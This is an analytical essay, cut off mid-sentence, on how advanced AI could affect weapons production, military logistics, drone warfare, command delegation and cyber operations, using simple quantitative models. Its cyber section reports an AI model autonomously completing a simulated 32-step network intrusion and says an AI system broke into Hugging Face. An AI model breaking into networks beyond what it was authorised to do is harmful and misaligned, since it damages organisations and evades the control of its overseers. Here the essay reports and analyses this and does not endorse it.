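Explosives could become the next limit on weapons production. In *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*, Roaten quotes an Army official on how long it takes to start making explosives and propellants. The United States closed its last TNT factory in 1986, and the replacement the Army ordered in November 2024 will not be ready before 2028.

Missiles need rocket motors as well. Two American companies make most of the large ones, and for years they depended on a single domestic supplier of ammonium perchlorate, the main ingredient of the propellant. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin agreed to raise its output of the newest Patriot interceptors from about 600 a year to 2,000 a year over seven years, which means doubling output roughly every four years. Missiles also need chips, and TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona took more than three years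 to go from groundbreaking to volume production. The motors that move a guided weapon's fins use rare-earth magnets, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply. A large new Pentagon-backed magnet plant in America is due to start up in 2028.

Ships take even longer to build. Work on the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020. Generous and colleagues give 2031 as its completion date. According to GAO, the programme estimates that the submarine is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date.

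Drones show how quickly production can grow when a product is small and simple. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world made 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, with output doubling about every 33 months. In the war in Ukraine, production of small drones that pilots steer by video began in artisan workshops and grew to more than two million a year.

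American fighter and tank production grew faster in the Second World War than shell production is growing today. By Denain and Rivière's figures, fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling every eight months, and tank production grew almost 4.5-fold a year, doubling every five and a half months. The United States achieved this largely by converting car factories, which already had buildings, machines and workers. Synthetic rubber had almost no existing industry, and building one took four years despite enormous government spending.

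### Robots that build factories

Production could grow much faster if robots built factories and more robots, as Aschenbrenner imagines. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought call this an "industrial explosion". Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates its speed from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that machines can do all human work but that technology otherwise stays at its 2017 level. If this economy reinvested everything it produced, its output would double in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time.

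Economic growth today is limited partly by a lack of workers for additional factories. Robots would remove that limit cheaply. A $30,000 robot that replaces human labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

A thousandfold increase in output requires about ten doublings. That would take about ten years if output doubled every year, two and a half years if it doubled every quarter, and more than 22 years at the growth rate of American shell production up to 2025.

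The doubling time depends mainly on how much new equipment factories can make and how long a new factory takes to start work. Let a be the equipment and buildings that the economy adds each year, after replacing what wears out, as a fraction of what it already has. If each addition takes L years to become productive, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−g × L)

and the doubling time is 0.69 / g years. With a = 1 and no delay, output doubles every eight months. A one-year delay lengthens this to 15 months and a two-year delay to 20. If people consumed enough to halve a, the doubling time with a one-year delay would be almost two years.

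Denain and Rivière report that a new factory takes six to nine months to build at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, Binder suggests that robot crews working around the clock could cut this to three to six months. Even with a three-month delay, doubling industrial capital every quarter would require each unit of capital to produce about 5.5 units of new capital a year. Binder's central estimate from American data is about 0.8, so quarterly doubling would also need far more productive machinery. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* explores some ways to raise productivity with existing technology, such as leaving out buildings and equipment that exist only to accommodate people.

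The first doubling would also be slower than the later ones, because the present economy makes few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder expects total output to take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand soared at the end of 2027, they think 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Their estimates leave out superintelligent managers and robots that build robots, so they are probably too low for the case Binder describes.

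Readers of *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* argued in the comments about whether advanced chips would be a bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, but conceded that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. A part such as a shell body can be a small share of an economy's costs and still stop production. But an AI that found a bottleneck could redesign products around it or spend much more on removing it. Binder also argues that a few tasks only people can do would not stop growth early. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

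The person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculation assumes full automation and a decision to reinvest. If both happened, the military effect could be large even without better weapons. If two rival states' economies doubled yearly, the one two years ahead would produce four times as much as the other. It could also build more test ranges and try many designs at once, although each missile would still need time to fly and each motor time to harden.

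### Decisions between a design and an operational force

Some programmes run late even when they have nothing to manufacture. The Pentagon spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX, new control software for GPS satellites. In late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. Faster programming might have helped, but GAO found in 2019 that problems were accumulating partly because the programme did not act on user feedback.

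A military can also produce new hardware without gaining a capability it can use. According to a June 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Army has made three attempts in eight years to give soldiers augmented-reality headsets, which overlay information on what the wearer sees. The programme produced thousands of devices but no operational capability.

In a chapter of Kreps et al., Fearon imagines that an AI works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. Factories and production processes would still require "a thousand tiny policy decisions", and turning the drones into a working force would require thousands more. People in different offices have different goals and don't share everything they know. Fearon compares the resulting limits to the laws of physics and cites Arrow's theorem that no voting rule for three or more options can satisfy a short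 list of reasonable conditions.

Suppose the army ranks three drones A, B, C, the navy ranks them B, C, A, and the air force ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three services prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so voting on pairs produces no winner. No perfect rule exists for combining such rankings, but the choice need not take years. A defence secretary can pick one of the drones, and wartime governments often make choices this way.

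AI could also take over many of the decisions. If 1,000 decisions must be made one after another and each waits two working days for an official, they take eight years at 250 working days a year. If an AI settles 900 of them within minutes, the other 100 take less than ten months. AI could also draft contracts, plan deliveries and detect when two offices are working from different assumptions. Training would take less time if software operated the weapons, because a program can simply be copied, while a new air force pilot needs years of instruction. Commanders would still have to learn what the drones could do, and exercises would reveal mistakes that nobody had predicted.

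In his Modern War Institute article, Lavelle suggests that AGI could cut the time military innovation takes from decades to weeks, but only for countries that prepare. He proposes that governments steadily buy large numbers of cheap, short-lived weapons, so that factories stay busy and manufacturers get used to changing designs. He also wants every platform to send its data back by satellite within seconds, so that the AI works on the problems troops face. The United States could begin both before advanced AI exists.

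However, officials would have to give the AI the authority to decide, and some would lose influence by doing so. They might also have good reasons to refuse, such as the risk that one wrong assumption would spread through every contract and training plan at once. A rival willing to take that risk could field its weapons sooner, but fewer of its people would be in a position to notice the mistake.

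## Transport, fuel and ammunition in war

After a factory delivers a weapon, the army still has to move it to the fighting and keep it supplied. Distance determines how long the first delivery takes. Throughput, the number of tonnes that ports, roads and airfields can handle per day, determines how much arrives after that. A force can use more supplies than it receives only until its stocks run out.

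### Distance and throughput

A ship sailing at 20 knots (nautical miles per hour) takes 12.5 days to cover 6,000 nautical miles, roughly the distance from California to the Philippines, and better planning can't shorten the trip at that speed. At 30 knots it would take just over eight days but burn more than twice as much fuel. Better forecasting could help more than speed, because a government that saw a crisis coming two weeks early could have the ship waiting nearby when the fighting started, although the forecast might be wrong.

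Aircraft cover the same distance in about 14 hours but carry far less. One cargo ship can carry 20,000 tonnes, as much as 400 aircraft carrying 50 tonnes each. When the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin in 1948, the Western allies supplied the city by air. According to the Stimson Center's *The Future of American Airpower*, they delivered 2.3 million tons in 277,500 flights, or just over eight tons per flight. Cargo ships of that size could carry the same amount in a little over a hundred loads.

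Airfields also have a maximum throughput. If an airfield has room to unload six aircraft at a time and each takes three hours, it can handle 48 a day, however many are waiting to land. Better loading plans and more forklifts might cut the unloading time to two hours, which would raise the maximum to 72 a day.

Trucks deliver less per day over longer distances because each truck makes fewer trips. If 100 trucks each carry 10 tonnes, drive at 50 km/h, take an hour to load and an hour to unload, and operate for up to 12 hours a day, including loading and unloading, they could deliver 3,000 tonnes a day to troops 50 km away, 1,500 tonnes at 150 km and 1,000 tonnes at 250 km. Halving the loading and unloading times would increase deliveries by a third at 50 km but by only 9% at 250 km, where the trucks spend most of the day driving.

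Models of Russia's invasion of Ukraine described by the Modern War Institute assumed that the Russian army had too few trucks to supply itself more than 160 km beyond the depots where its trains unloaded. Truck shortages also helped force the US Army to pause during its 2003 invasion of Iraq. Another Modern War Institute article, written early in the war in Ukraine, cited that pause and predicted that supply problems would slow Russia down but probably not stop it. Russia gave up its attack on Kyiv within weeks, partly because of strong Ukrainian resistance, but it was still fighting in Ukraine four years later. An army that has advanced too far for its trucks to supply it can often wait for supplies and then go on, but the defenders can also use the pause.

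### Fuel spent on delivering fuel

Vehicles that carry fuel also burn it. If they burn a share f of their cargo on each leg of a journey, the fraction that arrives after n legs is

fraction delivered = (1 − f)ⁿ

If transport uses up 10% of the remaining cargo on each leg, 59% arrives after five legs, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. If better engines or routes cut that share to 8%, 43% would arrive after ten legs, about a quarter more than at 10%. Ships use much less. A ship carrying 20,000 tonnes of cargo and burning 50 tonnes of fuel a day would burn only about 3% of its cargo's weight on a 12.5-day voyage.

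Mathematicians have worked out the best possible plan for an extreme case, in which a lone vehicle that can carry enough fuel for 1,000 km has to cross a wider desert and the driver can make extra trips to leave fuel along the way. With two full loads, the vehicle can cross 1,333 km. Crossing 2,000 km takes eight loads, and crossing 3,000 km takes 57. A superintelligent planner would also need 57 loads, unless it could change the problem, for instance by using a bigger tank or building a pipeline.

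### Shells in Ukraine

If a force starts with a stock S, uses u rounds a day and receives r, its stock lasts

days = S / (u − r)

Before the invasion of Ukraine, Russia had up to 20 million artillery shells, rockets and mortar rounds, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts*. In the spring of 2022 it fired up to 60,000 a day. At that rate, the stock would have lasted 11 months without resupply. Russia used most of it in two years and then had to ration its fire.

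By 2025 Russian factories were making about seven million rounds a year, or 19,000 a day. The Estonian service estimates recent use at 10,000 to 15,000 a day. At those rates, Russia would be able to rebuild its stock during the war. The Modern War Institute argues that the balance between supply and use matters more than the size of the old Soviet stockpile.

However, Polonska (2025) reported in *Russia uses 27,000 artillery shells daily against Ukrainian Defense Forces* that Ukraine's Ground Forces estimated Russia was firing about 27,000 shells a day in the first half of 2025. At that rate, Russian factories would have fallen short by about 8,000 a day. Russia has also bought five to seven million rounds from Iran and North Korea since 2023, which would have filled most but not all of that gap. The two estimates may count different types of ammunition, so it isn't clear whether Russia's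 stock was growing or shrinking.

Ukraine has had a much larger shortage. In March 2023 its defence minister said the country needed 356,400 shells a month, or about 11,800 a day, according to Forecast International's *The West is Underestimating Ukraine’s Artillery Needs* (2024). Euromaidan Press (2024) reported that Ukraine could fire only 3,600 a day then and no more than 2,000 a day by early 2024.

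Europe's production of 155 mm shells has since risen to more than two million a year, an EU commissioner said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). Adding the 36,000 the United States made in March 2026 brings the total to about 6,700 a day. Even if Ukraine received all of them, it would have little more than half what it asked for in 2023, though drones now do some of the work that artillery did then.

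Ukraine's allies were probably limited by their supply of shells rather than by transport. A 155 mm shell weighs about 45 kg, so 11,800 of them weigh about 530 tonnes, which the allies could have moved in 53 loads of a 10-tonne truck.

### Interceptors and missiles in the war with Iran

The United States relies mainly on Patriot and THAAD interceptors to stop ballistic missiles aimed at its bases. CSIS estimates that the US Patriot stock fell from 2,330 before the war with Iran to 1,030 at the April 2026 ceasefire, according to KIRO 7's *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles*. That is about 33 a day for 39 days. CSIS reports that about half of the 600 or so made each year go to allies, so American forces used more than four years' worth of their share in those 39 days.

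The table compares use with resupply. The interceptor totals come from an August news report cited in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026), and the other figures come from CSIS. Standard Missiles are interceptors fired from ships.

| Weapon | Used | New supply | Time to return to pre-war stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | about 1,700 | about 600 a year, half for allies | three years or more |
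| THAAD | about 200 | none since August 2023, due to resume by April 2027 | three years or more |
| Standard Missiles | about 150 | SM-6 output to exceed 500 a year | about two years |
| Tomahawk | more than 1,000 | output to exceed 1,000 a year | three years or more |
| JASSM | about 1,100 | large orders already in production | several months to a year |

The Pentagon keeps its stocks secret, and outside estimates vary. In July, Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* estimated that about 250 of the pre-war 452 THAAD interceptors remained. In August, *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors* (Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky, 2026) quoted unnamed sources whose figure would leave only about 90. The Congressional Budget Office is also more pessimistic than CSIS about replacement. It estimates that rebuilding interceptor stocks will take at least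 five years, even with faster production (Military Times, *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors*, 2026).

The shortage changed how American forces fought. Commanders stopped shooting at some missiles heading for empty parts of their bases, according to an NBC report cited in *US weapons stockpiles continue to dwindle* (Winkie and Cohen, 2026). Cohen and colleagues' sources say that warnings about stocks and Gulf allies' fear of retaliation both contributed to President Trump's decision to call off a large attack. The Pentagon's spokesman insists that the military has everything it needs.

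CSIS judged at the April ceasefire that the United States had enough missiles to continue the war with Iran. Cheap bombs had replaced most long-range missiles, and after a week Iran was launching 83% fewer drones and 90% fewer ballistic missiles than at the start. Low stocks posed a greater risk outside this war. AP's *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says* (2026) described American Patriot stocks in Europe as "beyond critical". Before the war, a commission set up by Congress had warned that a war with China could largely exhaust American munitions in three to four weeks, according to ABC News' *Iran war costs $38 billion as CBO warns of higher inflation*.

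### What better planning can save

Better planning can save no more than the difference between what a force uses now and the least that would do the job. Consider a fleet in which 70 of 100 trucks work, the average truck is 80% full, and drivers cover 1,000 km where the best routes would take 900. Perfect maintenance, loading and routing would multiply deliveries by at most

(100 / 70) × (100 / 80) × (1,000 / 900) ≈ 2

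Doubling deliveries with the same trucks would be a major military gain. But no plan could triple deliveries, and an already well-run fleet would improve less.

Measured savings are mostly modest and come from software simpler than advanced AI. The parcel company UPS estimates that route-planning software saves its American drivers about 100 million miles a year, or roughly seven miles per driver per working day. The US Air Force reported saving around 200 tonnes of fuel a week after it switched from a whiteboard to software to plan mid-air refuelling over the Middle East. There is less evidence for maintenance. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2022 that the armed services had made limited progress in predicting breakdowns after two decades of trying, and didn't consistently track the results.

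Better decisions can also save interceptors. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, firing two at once stops 96% of missiles and always uses two interceptors per missile. Firing one, checking the result and firing another only after a miss also stops 96%, but uses an average of 1.2. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* assumes that American forces used this "shoot-look-shoot" method against Iran. The method works only if there is time for a second shot, so an AI that assessed the first shot faster could make it possible more often. If a force already uses this method, even a perfect interceptor would only reduce the average from 1.2 interceptors per missile to one.

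New equipment can raise the limit more than planning can. A warship that runs out of missiles 2,000 nautical miles from port needs more than eight days to sail there and back at 20 knots, plus perhaps two days to reload. If it spends ten days in the combat zone between trips, it can empty its launchers about once every 20 days. If it could reload at sea in one day, it could empty them about every 11 days. The US Navy tested equipment for reloading at sea in 2024.

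### Forces that need less

The best reply to all these limits is that advanced AI could help design a force that needs far fewer tonnes of supplies. Accurate weapons have already reduced the tonnage needed for bombing. American and British bombers dropped 2.7 million tons of bombs in their campaign against Germany, according to the Stimson Center. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces carried out more than 13,500 strikes. If each strike used one 1,000-pound bomb, the total would be less than 7,000 tons, about 1/400 of the tonnage used against Germany. Accuracy explains only part of the difference, because Germany was a far larger target and that campaign lasted years.

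Artillery has more room to improve, because most shells fired in Ukraine are unguided. If one guided shell replaced ten unguided ones, the 530 tonnes a day in the earlier example would fall to 53. Each guided shell would need electronics that survive being fired, and the gunners would need to know exactly where the target was.

Smaller weapons save weight only against targets that a small warhead can destroy. The American LUCAS drone costs $35,000 and carries a 40-pound warhead about 500 miles, according to CSIS, while the far more expensive JASSM missile carries a 1,000-pound warhead. A LUCAS weighs about 80 kg and a JASSM about a tonne. Against a parked aircraft or a radar dish, one LUCAS may be enough, which saves more than 90% of the weight. Matching the JASSM's warhead weight would take 25 LUCAS drones, which together weigh about twice as much as the JASSM, and 25 small explosions might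 still not break a bunker that a single large explosion would.

Removing the crews from a heavily armoured force would directly save only a small share of its supplies, because food and water are a small part of what it consumes. A hypothetical brigade might need 300 tonnes of fuel, 100 of ammunition and 60 of food and water a day. Without people, it would save at most the 60 tonnes of food and water, or 13% of the total. But vehicles with no crew to protect could carry much less armour. If they weighed half as much and burned half as much fuel, the brigade would save another 150 tonnes a day.

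Unmanned vehicles need spare parts, technicians and radio links that an enemy can jam. Batteries are heavy. A thousand small robots that each use 10 kilowatt-hours a day would need about 40 tonnes of batteries, plus nearly three tonnes of diesel a day for generators to recharge them.

Local manufacture mainly saves time and avoids unnecessary stock. A depot might hold two each of 2,000 kinds of spare part and use only 100 parts in a month. A workshop that could print any of them would need material for 100 parts instead of 4,000 parts in stock. But the metal or plastic still has to be delivered, so printing an item that troops use constantly saves little transport. Purifying water on the spot saves more transport, and armies already do it.

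Together, these changes could cut the invented brigade's daily supply needs from 460 tonnes to 190. This assumes that guided weapons cut ammunition to 10 tonnes a day, lighter vehicles halve fuel to 150, and the remaining people, spare parts and batteries need 30. A truck fleet just able to supply the old brigade 50 km from its depot could supply the new one about 190 km away.

That estimate leaves out replacements for lost machines, which could be the largest new need. Weisiger expects each side in a war between strong opponents to target whatever system gives the other an advantage, so a force built around advanced AI would need constant replacements. The rate of resupply would then limit what the force could do. If the brigade lost 500 robots a day, each weighing 200 kg, replacing them would take another 100 tonnes of supplies a day, and the same trucks could supply it only up to about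 110 km away.

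## Large changes that need no new physics

Even with limits on propellants, factories and trucks, advanced AI might transform war by making existing kinds of weapons cheaper, more accurate, more numerous and better coordinated. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks with tanks, radios and aircraft, which France also had. Nobody could have predicted that result from the weapons' performance alone. As CSET explains, Germany had separated its tank units from its foot soldiers and built its operations around speed.

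CSET defines a revolution in military affairs as a new combination of operations and organisation, often driven by technology, that makes earlier ways of fighting obsolete. By that definition, doing familiar things faster is a revolution only if it forces opponents to abandon their way of fighting. CSET thought AI unlikely to cause such a revolution soon, but it was judging older systems that often failed outside the conditions they were trained for.

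*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Burdette and colleagues (2026), divides the problem into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It concludes that the United States might have to change how it normally fights to benefit from AI.

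### Three hundred good aircraft against 950 simple ones

For decades the Pentagon has preferred small numbers of excellent, expensive aircraft. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a summary of the RAND report, explains why AI could reverse that preference. An aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and an air force could store it for years like a missile. The report estimates that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 would cost a little over a fifth as much as China's J-20, a piloted stealth fighter.

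In the report's main example, 300 superior aircraft, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, fight 950 simpler ones. The calculation uses equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War. Let A and B be the numbers of aircraft on each side, and a and b the rates at which one aircraft destroys enemies. If every aircraft can always find and attack an enemy,

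losses of A per minute = b × B

losses of B per minute = a × A

The quantity a × A² − b × B² therefore stays the same throughout the battle, so the side with the larger value of lethality × number² wins. This is Lanchester's square law. The number is squared because an extra aircraft adds firepower and also gives the enemy another target to deal with. The superior force scores 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the simpler one 950² = 902,500, so the simpler force wins with about 304 aircraft left, the square root of the difference. If each superior aircraft cost as much as a J-20, the winner would have spent two-thirds as much as the loser.

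Lanchester's linear law gives the opposite result. Suppose the aircraft fight one-on-one duels, and the superior aircraft win nine duels for every one they lose. Each side's strength is then its lethality times its number of aircraft, or 2,700 against 950, and the superior force wins after losing about 106 aircraft. ScienceBlog describes the better jets as killing nine enemies for each loss, which, taken literally, is the linear law.

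| Assumption | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| Square law, all 950 fight at once | Simpler force | about 304 |
| Square law, the 950 arrive in two equal waves | Superior force | about 200 |
| Linear law | Superior force | about 194 |

The square law suits battles in which everyone can shoot at once and move on to a new target after each kill. The linear law suits a narrow mountain pass, where only the soldiers in front can fight. It also describes artillery firing blindly into an area, because a larger force in the same space offers more targets. Air battles probably fall between the two. If strength depends on numbers raised to some power between 1 and 2, the 950 aircraft in the RAND example win only when that power is above about 1.9, which is close to the square law. But the price of 300 J-20s would buy about 1,400 robots, which would win at any power above about 1.4.

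The row with two waves shows where better coordination could matter most. Software that brought all 950 aircraft to the same place at the same time would turn a defeat into a victory without any improvement to the aircraft themselves. An enemy would try to prevent this by jamming the aircraft's communications. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to presume that connectivity will be poor or absent in most future operations. Without reliable communications, the aircraft would have to follow a plan made before take-off or coordinate by watching each other.

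The ninefold advantage is Burdette and colleagues' estimate of how much more lethal Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was than the American P-51 in the Second World War. They suspect that nobody can do much better against a sophisticated opponent. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition destroyed almost 100 tanks for each one it lost, but Iraq was not a sophisticated opponent. Under the square law, Iraq would have needed about ten times as many tanks to offset a hundredfold advantage in lethality. It is uncertain whether AI could give one major power that kind of lead over another, so the ninefold ceiling may not hold.

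### When a few more missiles change everything

Lanchester's equations assume continuous fire, as from machine guns. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, points out that missiles and drones instead arrive in salvos, and that defenders can shoot some of them down. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, developed separate equations for this. In simplified form,

ships lost = (accurate missiles fired − missiles intercepted) / hits needed to disable a ship

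Suppose three warships can each intercept ten missiles in the time available, or 30 in total. If seven small boats fire four missiles each, the warships stop all 28. Adding three more of these cheap boats raises the total to 40, and if two hits disable a ship, the ten missiles that get through are enough to disable all three.

Hughes's equations persuaded him that navies should spread their strength across many ships, although he had set out to show that they should concentrate it in a few capable ones. A weaker fleet that spreads out and fires first can destroy a stronger one. The warships might still find and sink the boats before the boats fired, and could carry more interceptors if their navy had enough in stock. But if almost any coastal state could afford a large enough salvo, large surface ships would have to stay far from shore. Cheaper production of ordinary boats and missiles would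 then have fundamentally changed naval war.

### Drones in Ukraine

Small drones cause up to 70% of battlefield casualties in some parts of the Ukrainian front, according to Foreign Affairs' *America's Drone Delusion*. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. Davis calculates that an army could build more than 130 FPV drones for the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile. If one drone in ten succeeded, they would destroy 13 targets. The drones also fly over four times as far as a Javelin, and their pilots can stay hidden in a trench.

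Davis estimates that one pilot can attack an approaching tank six times before the tank is close enough to fire back. With a 10% chance of success per attack, and assuming the attacks are independent, the pilot has a 47% chance of stopping the tank.

The drones rely on parts that became cheap over decades. A satellite navigation receiver now costs 0.13% of what it did in 1980, according to Davis, and weighs less than two playing cards.

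AI could make existing drones much more effective by helping more of them hit their targets. If better software raised the success rate from 10% to 40%, the same number of drones would make four times as many successful attacks, and programmers could send the update to drones already at the front. This would get around limits on production, but only for weapons that usually miss. A missile that already hits 90% of the time could score at most one-ninth more hits.

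Opponents also try to lower the success rate. Jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, so both armies now fly some drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, which carries a signal that jammers can't block. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, cites the fields of discarded fibre in Ukraine as an example of how quickly adversaries respond to a new technology. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees. Nets hung over roads are a cheap defence against drones with either kind of link.

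Another way to counter jamming is to have the drone complete the attack by itself. At 100 km/h, a drone crosses the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so its software only has to follow the target briefly. Davis reports that cheap drones in Ukraine already use AI to spot and track vehicles and sometimes to guide the final approach. Ground stations still do most of the analysis, because a powerful onboard processor would use too much of the drone's battery. Nets would still stop a drone that finishes the attack by itself, unless its software could find a gap.

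Davis compares this competition to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as hard as she can to stay in the same place. If both sides had equally good AI, it might speed up the competition without giving either a lasting advantage. But a side that could replace its drone software in a day while its enemy took a month would have an advantage for most of that month.

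Justin Bronk, a British specialist in air power, argues in *America's Drone Delusion* that Ukraine is a special case. He notes that neither side controls the air, and that both lost so many tanks and elite units early in the war that neither has managed a large combined attack since mid-2023. Instead, small groups of infantry advance slowly through minefields towards fixed defences, which makes them good targets for drones. An air force that controlled the sky could bomb drone workshops and stores, but thousands of drone pilots hiding in cellars would be much harder to find.

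Even so, the drones have fundamentally changed ground war along much of this front. Armies used to gather a large force before an attack, and a common rule was to have three attackers for each defender. Davis writes that a large group within range of cheap drones now attracts more drones and gets destroyed. Troops have to approach in small groups, come together briefly to take an objective, and scatter again.

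### Drones against a force that controls the air

The 2026 war with Iran is a partial test of Bronk's argument, because the United States did control the air. In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Scharre reports that Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region in 39 days. These attacks killed seven American service members, damaged or destroyed at least eight American aircraft and hit several radars. Scharre concludes that drones and AI are eroding the American technological advantage, and that the United States won't have the kind of lead in them that it once had in stealth and guided weapons.

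His figures don't separate drone damage from missile damage, so they are weak evidence about drones. Iran hurt a far stronger opponent, which a state in its position might not have managed 30 years earlier. But it could not keep up its early rate of fire or stop the American strikes. American forces had to ration interceptors but did not have to abandon their way of fighting, so in this war cheap drones changed the cost of an air campaign more than the way it was fought.

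Strong states can buy cheap drones too. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) suggests that large numbers of expendable drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. The Carnegie Endowment expects AI to spread through the American military more slowly in machines such as drones than in intelligence analysis and advice to commanders. A large peacetime military can postpone changes that Ukraine had to make to avoid losing territory.

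### Machines that hide and machines that search

AI that sorts through satellite images and radio intercepts would help an army find its enemy. Burdette and colleagues argue that AI could be just as useful for hiding. They describe "fog of war machines", software that coordinates decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. According to ScienceBlog, famous deceptions, such as the one before the Normandy landings, often depended on talented amateurs. Software could plan deceptions every day and adjust them as the enemy reacted.

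Suppose an army has 100 missile launchers and 900 decoys, and its enemy has 180 missiles that never miss. If the enemy can't tell launchers from decoys, it will destroy 18 launchers on average. Now suppose an AI flags 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 10% of the decoys. Its list has 180 targets, half of them real, so the same missiles destroy 90 launchers. If the army then improves its decoys until half of them fool the AI, the list grows to 540 targets, and the 180 missiles destroy only about 30 launchers.

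In this example, better analysis multiplies the damage by five and better decoys cut it by two-thirds. The result depends heavily on what the decoys cost. An inflatable launcher is cheap, but one that also gives off heat, leaves tracks and sends radio signals may cost so much that the army can afford only a few.

Edward Geist is one of the report's seven authors, so its case for hiding does not independently support the argument in his book about sensor fusion. Davis reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He thinks weather, jamming and deception will prevent a fully "transparent battlefield", but he also expects cheap sensors to make it very hard to gather a large force unseen. Both can be true, since an enemy may know that an army is preparing to attack without knowing which of its vehicles are real.

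If sensors clearly outperformed concealment, an army could no longer hide anything large and would have to fight differently. That would be a change in kind, whereas continued competition between better sensors and better decoys would be a change in degree, even if it became very expensive.

### How much command people can delegate

Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) predicts that after 2030 AI will entirely control at least the most decisive early battles, and that any military will lose if it keeps people in the loop, meaning that someone has to approve each attack. AI already helps prepare attacks. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces used it in the war with Iran to combine intelligence, rank targets and put together strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons assigned to a mission.

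The prediction is most convincing for defence against salvos. If 20 drones arrive within 30 seconds and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot, the officer can approve only six. A single order allowing automatic fire in a given area removes this delay, and some warships have had such an automatic mode for decades. When a strike on a bridge takes hours to prepare, a five-second approval makes no difference.

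Faster planning also has diminishing returns because forces move slowly. A staff that cuts its planning time from a day to an hour can respond to what the enemy is doing now rather than what it did yesterday, which could decide a campaign. Cutting it again to a minute would help a tank battalion much less than it would help missile defence, because tanks driving at 40 km/h would still need an hour to reach a position 40 km away.

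Burdette and colleagues expect armies to keep something close to "mission command", in which senior leaders set the objectives and local commanders decide how to reach them. Other people expect AI to concentrate command in one machine at headquarters, or to leave each swarm to decide for itself. The argument for mission command is that headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't. Better reasoning at both levels would not remove this difference, but a fast and reliable network would, so the argument is strongest where the enemy can jam or cut communications.

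If they are right, AI would only speed up a familiar system of command. It would change command more fundamentally if an army whose officers approved each important decision could no longer compete with one that had delegated those decisions to machines. The war with Iran can't show whether this would happen, because Iran had no comparable system.

### Breaking into networks and disabling a country

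Cyberweapons are software, so they avoid most of the limits on materials and transport. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much of an attack AI can carry out on its own. One test uses a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture completely. Models from 2024 rarely got beyond the first few steps. In spring 2026 the institute reported that one model had completed the attack in some of its attempts.

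The simulated network had no staff trying to catch the intruder, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. But AI systems have also broken into real organisations, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, so the simulations have some bearing on real attacks. Disabling a defended state would still take much more than breaking into one network.

A country's electricity, communications and military supply run on many separate networks. If an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling each of 20 networks, and the attempts are independent, it will disable 16 on average but has only about a 1% chance of disabling all of them. If the networks share faulty software, however, the attempts are not independent, and one flaw could let the attacker into nearly all of them at once. The defenders will also disconnect machines, switch to backups and start repairs, so the attacker has to exploit the disruption quickly.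 For example, a two-day blackout would do little to help an invasion fleet that needs two weeks to arrive.

Some cyberattacks cause physical damage. Dumbacher cites Stuxnet, a program that slowed Iran's uranium enrichment by interfering with its centrifuges, which delayed the nuclear programme but didn't end it. She argues that advanced AI is an information technology and has military effects only through hardware or infrastructure. That is true but not very reassuring, because modern armed forces connect most of their hardware to software. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, expects AI to affect some of the factors that make cyber operations strategically important more than others.

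AI could eventually help defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to protect everything. If software has N flaws and an attacker has a chance p of finding each one,

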